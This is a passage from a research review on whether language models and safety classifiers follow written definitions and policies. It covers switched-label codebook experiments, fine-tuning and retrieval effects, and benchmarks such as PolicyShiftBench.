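A study of recorded sales calls comes close to that last condition. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could judge whether a snippet of conversation touched on a topic such as the customer's problems or who makes the buying decision. The prompt contained a brief statement of the task and either up to 100 labeled snippets or guidance that the model had written for itself after reading the same snippets, as a list of criteria or a prose description. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks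 a randomly chosen snippet that fits the topic above one that doesn't. The models scored 69.3% with the raw examples and about 76% with either kind of written guidance.

On a second accuracy measure, adding raw examples to the prompt lowered the average score from 71.5% with none to 60.7% with 100, probably because 100 snippets averaging nearly 300 words make a very long prompt. Reading examples also did little to improve the descriptions the models wrote, which scored 71.5% when the models had seen no examples and 72.6% when they had read 100. The models seem to have already known what a customer's problem sounds like, so they had little to learn from the examples. Beno's models, by contrast, had no way of knowing how Agent Approve classifies a deleted package folder.

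*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of examples adding little or nothing. One model labeled texts according to a written criterion, such as whether a joke has good delivery. A second model saw only the labeled texts and tried to write the instruction that had produced the labels. The researchers scored the reconstructed instruction by how well it reproduced the original labels on new texts. For 449 criteria, they added four examples to the first model's definition, two marked yes and two marked no. The score rose by only 0.006 bits for two of the models, far below the noise of about 0.05 bits, and fell slightly for three smaller ones.

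Spangher and colleagues suggest that the models may already have absorbed the concepts. A simpler explanation is that the first model had labeled the four examples itself, so they couldn't correct its reading of the definition. Beno's examples came from a rulebook that the tested models had never seen, and some contradicted what a model would otherwise have guessed.

Format matters for some models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives several models two solved questions before each question in a school science test, either written into the prompt or laid out as earlier turns of a chat. One model scored between 27% and 41% with the first layout, depending on the wording of the instructions, and about 73% with the second. Another scored 88% with both. In Beno's study, giving the general instructions once instead of 27 times raised one weak model's recall by 6.7 points and lowered another's by 11.1.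 Rotman and colleagues found that smaller models did better with criteria lists written by larger models but worse with the larger models' prose. Clef Flash also did better with lists than with prose.

### The study's limits

The biggest complication in Beno's results is that the labelers' rulebook contained boundaries that the one-sentence definitions omit, and the models that wrote the examples had read it. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the second labeler and the author of the main set of examples. Beno acknowledges that a model that had only the definition and didn't flag `rm -rf node_modules` may have read the definition sensibly but narrowly. The recall gains therefore partly measure how much the definitions left out.

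This result is still useful to someone who has to enforce a policy, because the labels represent what the policy's owner wants. But it is a lopsided comparison of rules with examples, and the prose control is the fairer test.

The wording of the definitions could also matter. Sharma and colleagues had an earlier version, Jev 1.13, rank support tickets by a rule that adds up the urgency of the problem, the customer's anger and the customer's account type. Rewording that rule changed accuracy by as much as 24 points. Beno used only one wording for each definition, so some might have worked better if phrased differently. But the gain is unlikely to come from a few poorly worded definitions, because it is an average over 23 rules and appeared on every model.

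Because the calls are synthetic, the interruption rates may not match those in real use. GPT-6 wrote many of the harmless calls to look dangerous, and a real working day probably contains more obviously harmless calls. On the other hand, a real installation might use more rules, and each extra rule is another chance of a false alarm. The test calls are also shorter than Beno intended, with 75% of them under one kilobyte against a target of 55%. On the 20 longest holdout calls, ten models caught every violation when given the whole call but only 65.2% when Beno cut it off at 16 kilobytes, a problem that no rule text can solve.

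Beno also has a commercial interest. Agent Approve has since chosen Jev 1.14 as the main model for its policy engine and written its default rules with examples and counterexamples. That interest gives Beno a reason to report few interruptions, but less reason to favor examples over definitions. Beno has released the dataset, the rule texts and the code, so others can repeat the comparison.

After seeing each rule's overall scores, Beno had models write the example lists. Beno also designed the later controls after seeing earlier results on the same holdout. The models that wrote the examples never saw the scores, but Beno could have steered the design toward rules or models where a gain was likely. Beno calls the later results exploratory.

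### Transfer to new scenarios

After the first round of studies, Beno built 16 new families with 320 calls to test whether the gains depended on the original scenarios. Adding examples raised recall for 22 of the 23 models and reduced interruptions for 21. Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and its interruptions fell from 15 of 60 harmless calls to 4. Both recall figures are lower than on the original holdout, but the gain is slightly larger. Clef Flash gained almost 20 points of recall but interrupted 7 harmless calls, up from 3. Only Classify-1 lost recall, and the loss was within the margin of error.

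Beno had already used these scenarios in a first test, which had to be repeated because it changed the placement of the general instructions along with the rule text. The reuse would be more serious if someone had revised the example lists between the two tests, but Beno describes no such revision. A more important limit is that GPT-6 wrote both the old and new calls, and the same rulebook decided the labels. Calls from real developers' agents, labeled by people, would be a harder test.

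## Codebooks with the definitions switched: label names, definitions and nearby examples in conflict

Social scientists use codebooks to decide unclear cases when they label texts, such as whether a news report describes a protest. Because people have already labeled many of these texts by hand, codebooks are useful for testing whether a model applies the written definition or its own idea of a protest.

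Codebooks can define the same label very differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of protest in four codebooks. ACLED, a widely used record of political violence, requires at least three people who turn up in person and don't use violence themselves. CAMEO, a scheme for coding news events automatically, counts riots and hunger strikes as protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which tracks crowds in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes online protests. The CCC classifies a crowd that gathers in favor of a policy as a "rally", CAMEO classifies it as "diplomatic cooperation", and ACLED doesn't count it as a protest.

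Halterman and Keith call these definitions stipulative, meaning that a researcher has fixed the sense of a word for a particular purpose, so none of them is the correct one. A researcher studying whether peaceful protests embolden a government's other opponents, for example, has to leave riots out. Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests raised an outcome slightly and violent events lowered it sharply. When the codebook left open whether violent events counted as protests, the estimated effect of protests stayed wrong even as the simulated model's labeling errors approached zero.

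A codebook entry usually has a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications about what else belongs or doesn't, and perhaps an example and a counterexample with reasons. In BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, "riot" covers crowds that turn violent and violent clashes between sizeable groups, but a clarification excludes cases where either side is a state force. So a mob that beat up police officers during a raid on a gambling den belongs under "violent political demonstration", even though most people would call it a riot and it doesn't sound very political.

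### Testing for the everyday meaning

A model that relies on the everyday meaning of the label will get the gambling raid wrong. Halterman and Keith (2024) designed tests for this kind of failure in *Codebook LLMs* and ran them on small open models. The tests used three sets of human-labeled texts: the CCC's protest reports, the Pakistan reports, and party manifesto sentences sorted by policy position.

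Given a definition from the codebook word for word, most of the models nearly always returned the right label. Applying the definitions was harder. In one test, the researchers added a note that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" and added a remark supporting elephants to some of the documents. A model passes if it rejects the category when both the note and the remark are present, and otherwise gives the same label as before. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly. Both also did worse when the researchers replaced the labels with neutral names such as LABEL_1 or shuffled the real labels among the definitions.

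Halterman and Keith also read some of Mistral's mistakes. One news report contained the word "rally" in its first sentence, and the model labeled it a rally, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Another text called for more spending on education. The model's first choice was the label for favoring welfare, whose entry explicitly excludes education.

Fine-tuning on thousands of labeled texts raised Mistral's F1 score on the Pakistan reports from .53 to .82. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct) into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers averaged over the categories. But the model might have improved only by picking up the coders' habits.

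### Switching the definitions

Mishra and colleagues went back to the same three datasets in November 2026 to find out. They left every definition as it was, along with its clarifications and examples, and attached it to a different label. Here is a simplified version with three categories:

| Definition | Usual label | Label in the switched codebook |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd gathers to express disapproval | PROTEST | RALLY |
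| A crowd gathers to show support | RALLY | MARCH |
| A crowd walks a route together | MARCH | PROTEST |

Suppose teachers gather outside a governor's office to denounce a budget cut. A model should answer RALLY if it follows the switched codebook and PROTEST if it relies on the usual meanings of the labels. The answer MARCH would fit neither the codebook nor the usual meanings.

The researchers made ten such rearrangements per dataset, in which no definition kept its own label. They tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents under each rearrangement. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column, added for comparison, is the share of answers that would match the definition if a model picked labels at random.

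| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (CCC) | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 | 12.5 |
| Pakistan (BFRS) | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 | 8.3 |
| Manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 | 2.0 |

On the protest reports, Mistral followed the definitions slightly less often than random guessing would. It did a little better on the other two datasets, but in all three it kept the original label far more often than chance. Mishra and colleagues suggest this tendency was strongest on the protest data because there are only eight labels and names like "rally" and "march" are already so informative.

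The Pakistan results are messier because nearly two-thirds of the answers matched neither the definition nor the original label. Many of these must be ordinary mistakes, since Mistral's F1 on the Pakistan reports was only about .55 with the codebook intact. But the switch probably also confused the model, as flipped labels on film reviews confused Llama 3.1 8B.

Bigger models may do somewhat better. In a smaller test with 200 documents and a single rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B followed the switched definitions on 24.5% of both the protest and the Pakistan reports, but kept the original label on 57% of the protest reports and 45% of the Pakistan reports. On the manifestos, which had 49 labels to choose from, it never followed the switched definitions and kept the original label about half the time.

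### What fine-tuning taught the models

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the human labels, separately for each dataset, and repeated the test with the same documents and rearrangements. The training sets ranged from 4,710 protest reports to 20,978 Pakistan reports. All six fine-tuned models became more accurate under the normal codebook.

All six also kept the original labels more often under the switched codebooks, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points, and the share rose in each of the 60 individual comparisons. Adherence to the definitions fell by three or four points for both models on the protest reports and didn't change reliably in three other cases. It rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos, but agreement with the original labels rose more there, by 4.6 points.

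This is not very surprising, because the usual label is always the right one in the training data, so training does not reward checking the codebook's current definitions. If a team fine-tunes a model on one version of its codebook and later revises the definitions, the model may keep applying the old version while its answers still look sensible.

### Similar examples and a simple vote

A team can also raise accuracy without any training by adding labeled texts that resemble the new one to the prompt. A small separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content, and a program retrieves the labeled texts whose lists are closest to the new text's. Mishra and colleagues retrieved 8 examples for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each protest report and 20 for each Pakistan report. Similar examples worked better than random ones in all twelve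 comparisons. Retrieving the closest texts overall also worked better than retrieving the closest two from every category, even though the second method put 98 examples in the manifesto prompts.

Similar texts often share a label, so a model could do well by copying labels from the retrieved examples. To test how well copying alone would work, the researchers replaced the language model with k-nearest-neighbor classification, which doesn't use the definitions and gives a new text the most common label among the k labeled texts closest to it.

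The table shows F1 scores on the test texts, with Mistral-7B as the language model.

| Dataset | Codebook only | Codebook and similar examples | Vote of the same examples, no language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | .658 | .677 | .649 |
| Pakistan | .548 | .774 | .760 |
| Manifestos | .404 | .551 | .515 |

On the Pakistan reports, the examples raised Mistral's score by .226, and the vote alone recovered 93% of that gain. On the manifestos, the vote recovered 75%. On a second set of texts, the figures were 88% and 74%. The examples helped too little on the protest reports for such a percentage to be meaningful. Of the experiments covered so far, this one measures most directly how much of the benefit of examples a program can get from surface similarity.

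Still, the vote only shows that copying would have been enough. Mistral could have reached many of the same answers some other way, and it didn't behave exactly like the vote. When all the examples retrieved for a manifesto sentence had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%, so Mistral sometimes wrongly departed from the label they shared. When the two leading labels were nearly tied, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the vote only 28.9%, so it seems to do more than copy the most common label when the examples disagree.

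In one prompt, Mistral had to label the sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit", from the Welsh party's manifesto. The coders had labeled it market regulation. The prompt's eight examples, all from Plaid Cymru, had six different labels between them. Mistral answered economic growth, the label of the closest example, which was about wanting a successful Welsh economy. The fourth example had the correct label. Choosing the most common label would also have failed, because the correct label appeared only once and two others appeared twice each.

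Mistral's score on the manifestos fell from .551 to .483 without examples from the same manifesto, which a researcher starting on a new party wouldn't have. The Pakistan texts may also be unusually easy to match, because Halterman and Keith couldn't obtain the original newspaper stories. They used short summaries by the project's own coders, who probably described similar events in similar words.

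Rare categories do badly under this method. Among the protest reports that coders had labeled as demonstrations, only 12% had at least one demonstration among their ten retrieved examples. This is hard to see in the usual F1 score, which gives common categories more weight. With every category weighted equally, Llama 3.3 70B's score on the protest reports fell from .480 with the codebook alone to .411 when the examples were added.

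### When the definitions and the examples disagree

The retrieved examples had always agreed with the codebook until the last part of the study, when Mishra and colleagues made them disagree. They swapped two labels in each dataset: protest with rally, assassination with terrorism, and support for welfare with support for environmental protection. They made the swap in the definitions, in the labels on the retrieved examples, or in both, and kept the retrieved texts the same.

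The first of these situations arises when a research team changes its codebook but forgets to update its old examples. The next table gives F1 scores on the test texts. In the first two score columns, an answer counts as correct if it follows the switched definitions.

| Model and dataset | Definitions switched, examples keep old labels | Definitions switched, examples relabeled to match | Nothing switched |
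|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | .221 | .567 | .677 |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | .370 | .739 | .774 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | .415 | .529 | .551 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protests | .279 | .597 | .639 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Pakistan | .392 | .793 | .806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | .433 | .563 | .570 |

Relabeling the examples raised the score by between .114 and .401, and on the Pakistan reports and manifestos it brought the models most of the way back to their normal performance. The low scores in the first column still overstate how well the models followed the new definitions, because the swap doesn't affect every document. About half of the Pakistan reports have nothing to do with assassination or terrorism. A model that ignored the new definitions would still get most of those right and score around .40, roughly what both models scored.

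Examples with the old labels can also make a model worse at following a new codebook. On the Pakistan reports, Llama 3.3 70B scored .562 with the switched definitions and no examples, but .392 when the researchers added twenty similar examples with the old labels. When they moved every label instead of two, Mistral scored about .02 with the old examples and between .49 and .70 with relabeled ones.

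The reverse conflict, with the original definitions and relabeled examples, tests how well a codebook protects a model from bad examples. The codebook gave little protection on the Pakistan reports, where Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from .806 to .430. The same model held up much better on the protest reports, though mainly because of the label names. Swapping the labels on the examples lowered its score by .314 when the prompt contained only examples, by .095 when the prompt also listed the category names, and by .072 when it contained the full codebook. The names "protest" and "rally" are probably informative enough to the model that the definitions added little.

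A further control supports this. The researchers again used the switched definitions and old examples, but replaced the familiar label names with neutral identifiers. Mistral's score on the protest reports rose from .221 to .480, perhaps because the familiar names had made it harder to follow the definitions. On the Pakistan reports, its score rose only from .370 to .400.

### How much can switched labels show?

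Switched codebooks are a somewhat unfair test. A reader who finds "rally" defined as a hostile crowd has good reason to suspect a misprint, and a model that keeps using the word normally might be doing what most users would want. A switched codebook is a stress test, and Mishra and colleagues don't propose it as a realistic set of categories. Nobody in these studies gave the same switched codebooks to human coders, so we don't know how often people would slip back into the usual meaning.

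Models are also sensitive to codebook changes that nobody could mistake for an error, which makes the results from switched definitions harder to set aside. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on a codebook where small differences in wording matter. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding. The models' average F1 was .457 with only the label names, .574 with short definitions added, and .633 with worked examples and rules for the confusing cases added as well.

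The researchers then reversed only the order of the entries in the fullest codebook. The models gave different answers on 21.2% of the texts, but accuracy barely changed, from .619 to .625. Reversing the shorter codebook changed 25.5% of the answers. Examples and boundary rules may have made the models' answers slightly more consistent, but He, Brandt and colleagues report these figures without margins of error.

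They also switched the labels, and F1 fell to between .064 and .191 depending on the prompting method. This test is weaker than the one by Mishra and colleagues because the instructions and some of the definitions still contained the original names. The prompts were therefore contradictory, so the low scores can't be attributed to habit alone.

Another objection is that Mishra and colleagues tested mostly small models. Four of the five have 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, is two years old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives some reason to expect newer models to do better. The three authors and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 published political science studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the recent models agreed with the humans about as often as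 the humans agreed with each other. They also tended to disagree over the same texts that divided the humans.

That is good news about the labels these models produce, but the label names and definitions in those codebooks never conflicted. Someone would have to run the switched codebooks on current models to find out whether they now follow the definitions, and the experiment wouldn't be expensive.

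The most important practical objection is that people rarely swap two labels. They move a boundary, for example by deciding that insults between gamers now count as toxic, or by telling a safety classifier to allow something it used to block. Switched codebooks keep the old boundaries, so they can't test whether a model would follow a new one.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) come closer to testing that in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They asked nine models to find toxic comments in several datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity or hate speech, and sometimes supplied the definition from a different dataset. The models flagged too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when given narrow definitions that required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when given broad definitions that covered any kind of disruptive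 behavior.

So we can't conclude that models ignore definitions. They may be better at broadening or narrowing a word's usual meaning than at replacing it. But their stated confidence was about the same with a wrong definition, averaging between 85% and 91%, as with no definition, where it averaged 87%. That seems reasonable if the number expresses how sure a model is given its instructions, but it means that a team can't use confidence to detect that it has pasted in the wrong policy.

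Correcting individual mistakes was harder than shifting the overall rate. When a model had mislabeled a comment with no guidance, adding definitions, examples or an automatically tuned prompt corrected the label only 34.8% of the time, and 20.8% of the time if the model had been more than 90% confident. Random guessing between the two possible labels would have corrected half of the mistakes.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a comment toxic, then measured how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of .41. They suggest using this as a simple check when choosing a model. The modest correlation doesn't prove that prior understanding caused the accuracy, but it fits the idea that a model does best on a policy that already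 partly matches its understanding.

### When the reference labels depart from the codebook

All of these scores depend on human labels, which can also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues found 40 protest reports in their training data that appeared more than once, word for word, with different labels, so no reading of the codebook could match every label.

Tai and Li, who had also worked on the switched-codebook study, looked at this more systematically in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026). They ran Llama 3.3 70B on the Pakistan reports, picked out the categories where it did worst, and read a handful of the texts behind each common mistake. They then decided whether the model had broken a clear rule, the codebook was unclear, the human label was questionable, or the case called for a new rule that only the researchers could supply.

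One weak category was violence by the state against civilians, where the model found only 46% of the cases, partly because the labels were inconsistent. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the homes of suspected militants were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li left that part of the codebook alone, since rewriting it to match those labels would only have improved the score.

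Other mistakes did come from the codebook. The category "other" had hardly any conditions, and the entry for assassination allowed coders to include any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had targeted the victim. Tai and Li rewrote both entries to state the missing conditions. On held-out texts, F1 rose from .429 to .535 for "other" and from .725 to .771 for riots. They had not changed the riot entry, so the riot score probably rose because fewer riots were now labeled "other".

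Codebooks leave out some of what human coders know. Tai and Li give the example of a codebook for spotting when politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached a chance-corrected agreement of .78 after several rounds of training, while other people who had only the published codebook reached about .43. The original team had presumably settled many cases by discussing them.

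Previously labeled texts reflect coders' unwritten decisions, which the definitions leave out. A program that copies the labels of similar examples may therefore match the human labels better than a careful reader of the codebook could. The examples in Beno's study filled a similar gap. Whether copying is a fault depends on whether the researcher wants labels that follow the written policy or the coders' actual practice.

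Writing down the missing rules can help. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models. But different models can need different clarifications. When Tai and Li rewrote one entry in the credit-claiming codebook to fix a mistake that Google's Gemma kept making, Gemma's F1 on that category rose by .044 and Llama's fell by .029.

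## Safety classifiers given a rewritten policy

A company that screens posts, images or chatbot replies may have to revise its policy when it enters a new country or meets a new kind of scam. The revision usually moves a boundary, such as allowing nudity in medical pictures. The switched codebooks couldn't test this kind of change. Whether a safety classifier follows the revision depends first on how it receives the policy.

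### Classifiers that never read the policy

As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers train a traditional safety classifier on thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. It is not given the policy itself. It is fast and cheap to run, but every policy change requires collecting new labels and retraining.

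A policy-conditioned classifier reads the written policy together with each item, as the decision models in Beno's study did. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and the model would reason about each post before returning a verdict. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, surveyed eleven moderation systems and found that only three, including gpt-oss-safeguard, are designed to take a policy as input.

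OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller 43.6%. The general models they were built from got about 32%, GPT-5 with reasoning got 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. These scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that decided each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right on only 48% of items, if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from these scores.

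OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It gives no figures, but the claim is credible because it counts against OpenAI's product. OpenAI combines the two designs in its own services. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review.

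None of these tests changes a policy and checks whether the verdict changes with it, so they measure accuracy but not adherence.

### One image under two policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a test for this called PolicyShiftBench. It uses images, and its policies come from realistic settings such as a family platform, a news archive or a medical reference site. Two of the policies they wrote, one for a museum's digital archive and one for a lingerie shop, reverse each other on these two pictures:

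| Image | Museum archive | Lingerie shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nude classical statue | Allow | Block |
| Model in a bikini | Block | Allow |

To label the images, the researchers had three vision models record facts about each one, such as whether it contains swimwear or is a work of art, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A short program then applied each policy to those facts as a logical rule. Any change in an image's correct label therefore comes from a difference between the policies.

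Each test prompt contains one image and seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as violence, privacy or drugs and other regulated goods. The model should block the image if it violates any of the seven. The benchmark has 2,000 prompts built from 265 images, and nearly every image should be blocked in some prompts and allowed in others. Half the prompts use 16 policies that also appear in the researchers' training data (the Adaptive split). The other half use 12 policies that the researchers held out of training (the Shift split).

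To compute the main score, Song and colleagues form every pair of prompts that share an image and risk category but have opposite correct answers. A pair counts only if the model gets both prompts right. They average the results within each group of prompts and then across groups.

Accuracy alone would hide the failure they are looking for. Suppose a model ignores the policy and always blocks the bikini picture. It is right under the museum policy and wrong under the shop's, so it scores 50% on accuracy and 0% on pairs. A model that ignores the policy but answers partly at random, blocking with probability p, also gets 50% accuracy. Its expected pair score is

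p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. A coin toss reaches that maximum, so a score near 25% is no evidence that a model uses the policy.

F1 is also misleading here. A model that blocked every image would catch all the violations, and half of its blocks would be correct, for an F1 of about 67%. Several guards score lower, between 50% and 60%.

### Results for guards and general models

Song and colleagues tested six specialized guards, along with general models that can read images. In the table, accuracy is the average of the two splits, and all figures are percentages.

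| Model | Type | Accuracy | Pairs, Adaptive split | Pairs, Shift split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 51.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | Guard | 53.4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Guard | 51.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 52.6 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 62.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 57.3 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 67.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
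| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | Trained on the task | 73.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Trained on the task | 78.1 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

All six specialized guards scored below chance on pairs, averaging between 1.6% and 10.5%. Scores that low mean the guards almost always gave an image the same verdict regardless of the policy. This is striking for SafeGuard-VL-RL, because its developers designed it to adapt to different policies.

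The general models did better, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But even Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, got only about half the pairs right. The Shift policies were new to all the models, though the two PolicyShiftGuard models had trained on the Adaptive policies. The 3B version's pair score fell from 79.0% to 50.5% on the held-out policies, while the 7B version's barely fell.

People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% of the time on one split and 90% on the other, so some labels are probably wrong or debatable. A few published figures for small models are also inconsistent, so the table omits those models. For example, Qwen3.5-2B has a reported accuracy of 66.4% and F1 of 18.2%, which is impossible on a balanced split unless the scoring dropped some answers.

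The benchmark also consists entirely of images near a boundary, so a guard that fails on most of these pairs may still catch nearly everything that all the policies prohibit. That is most of what its owner needs, but the guard will be unreliable when the policy changes.

### Training on opposite labels for the same item

PolicyShiftGuard began as a general model, Qwen2.5-VL. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples, each with an image, a set of policies and the correct answer, shuffling the order and names of the policies so that it couldn't rely on their position. They then trained it on 1,908 matched pairs in which the same image is allowed under one policy and blocked under another. Part of the training signal came from a penalty on each pair:

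max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | allowing policy)])

Here s is the score the model gives to the answer "block", and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only when s is higher under the blocking policy by at least m. A model that uses only the image gives both prompts the same score, so it always receives the full penalty.

The second stage raised the 7B model's average F1 from 72.9% to 76.9% with this penalty, but lowered it to 59.2% when the model trained on the same pairs without the penalty.

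The gains were uneven. The second stage raised the 7B model's pair score on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1% to 73.8%. The 3B model hardly changed. Shuffling the policies in the first stage had raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its pair score on held-out policies by 9.7 points. Most of the second stage's 12.9-point gain on held-out policies made up for that loss.

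Chakrabarti and colleagues use the same idea in Contradictory Example Training, which they present as a way to teach a model to interpret policies instead of memorizing one. Their 9-billion-weight model matched or beat much larger general models across seven areas of harm. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, relabels the same content after editing the rules, for example by adding an exemption or widening a rule's scope. The label may change in either direction or stay the same. When the rules changed between cases, SingGuard's most deliberate mode reached 74.2% accuracy, against 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. It still got about a quarter of the cases wrong after training on roughly three million examples.

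### Reasoning before the verdict

A safety classifier can also write out its reasoning before it decides. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety data, one to give the label directly and one to reason first. On two sets of custom policies, the reasoning version had an average F1 of 0.878 and the direct version had 0.845, in line with the 3% to 4% gain they report.

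Nearly all of that gain came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap with ordinary safety rules, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876. CoSA's policies can contradict those rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. The difference suggests that reasoning helps most when a model has to set aside what it learned in training. One sentence of reasoning worked as well as a long explanation on standard safety tests, but on the custom policies it recovered less than a third of the gain.

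The comparison also included WildGuard, a guard model whose prompt has no place for a policy. It scored 0.832 on standard safety tests and 0.688 on the custom policies. It couldn't have adapted to rules it never received, so the drop reflects its design more than its reasoning ability.

Adding conversations unrelated to safety, each with its own list of allowed and forbidden topics, raised the reasoning guard's score on custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893. The conversations probably helped because the model had to read the instructions to know what was allowed.

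Reasoning before answering had mixed results on PolicyShiftBench. It raised the average pair score of the general model Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8%, but each decision took 13 seconds instead of about a tenth of a second. Song and colleagues' own 7B guard did worse when trained to reason, with an average F1 of 64.0% after the first stage, compared with 72.9% without reasoning. They conclude that training the final decision directly works better than training free-form explanations. The result may not carry over to text, where Sreedhar and colleagues had found the opposite. Sreedhar and colleagues also took their training explanations from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and filtered them in several rounds.

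### Selecting the policy first

All the tests described so far gave the classifier the policy it needed, but a company with dozens of policies also has to find the right one. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find and apply the relevant policies when checking the behavior of AI agents. The model reads a record of what an agent did, along with short descriptions of the available policies. It requests the full text of up to five that seem to apply, then judges whether the agent's behavior was safe. During training, the researchers shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers, and added irrelevant and fake policies.

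RePolicy's average F1 on six benchmarks was 88.2%. A version trained without the selection step scored 85.8%, about 2.3 points lower. Most of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning on worked examples, which raised the average from 58.5% to 87.0%. The reinforcement learning that followed added 1.2 points on average, but it lowered the score on one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, from 72.2% to 62.8%.

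The model's selection accuracy also rose during reinforcement learning, from about 94.4% to 98.5%. But a selection counted as correct if the right policy was among those the model requested, and the average number of requests grew from 1.9 to 3.2. Some of the rise may come from requesting more. The model chose the fake policies less than 1% of the time, so it wasn't requesting at random.

When the library grew from 10 policies to 40, the model became slightly less accurate at selecting the right policy, but the average F1 of its verdicts rose from 86.1% to 88.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra policies may give the model useful context. If so, its verdicts don't always depend on the one policy that is supposed to decide the case. The researchers didn't edit a policy and check whether the verdict changed, and they assume that the library always contains a policy that applies.

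### A pilot with real privacy policies

Training a classifier on varied policies helps, but in one small experiment invented rules were better training material than real documents. The experiment, reported in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), used Certo, a decision model that chooses among possible actions under a stated rule. The standard version processes the situation, the rule and each action together. A faster version processes the actions separately so that it can store and reuse the results. When both had to pick the action a rule required from 17 options, the standard version was always right and the faster one was right 24% of the time.

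Rajput and colleagues tried to repair the faster version by training it on pairs of invented cases that differ in one fact. In one pair, the rule is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and only the date of the request changes. The share of new pairs on which the model got both cases right rose from 30% to 98.7%. But on 36 short questions about real insurance, policy and contract rules, it got half right both before and after this training.

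The researchers then continued the training in two ways. One model kept the invented material, while the other had 40% of its invented rule examples replaced with yes-or-no decisions about real privacy policies. They tested both models on contracts, a kind of document that neither had trained on. On one set of 332 questions, the model that kept the invented material scored 87.0% and the model with privacy policies scored 77.7%. On a second set of 80 questions, the scores were 96.3% and 80.0%.

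The drop is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone, but the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. The second model also saw both more legal text and fewer invented rules, so they can't tell which change caused the drop. Rajput and colleagues propose testing this with a third model, trained on fewer invented rules and no privacy policies, but they haven't done so. The pilot shows that one kind of legal text need not help with another, but not that real documents are bad training material.

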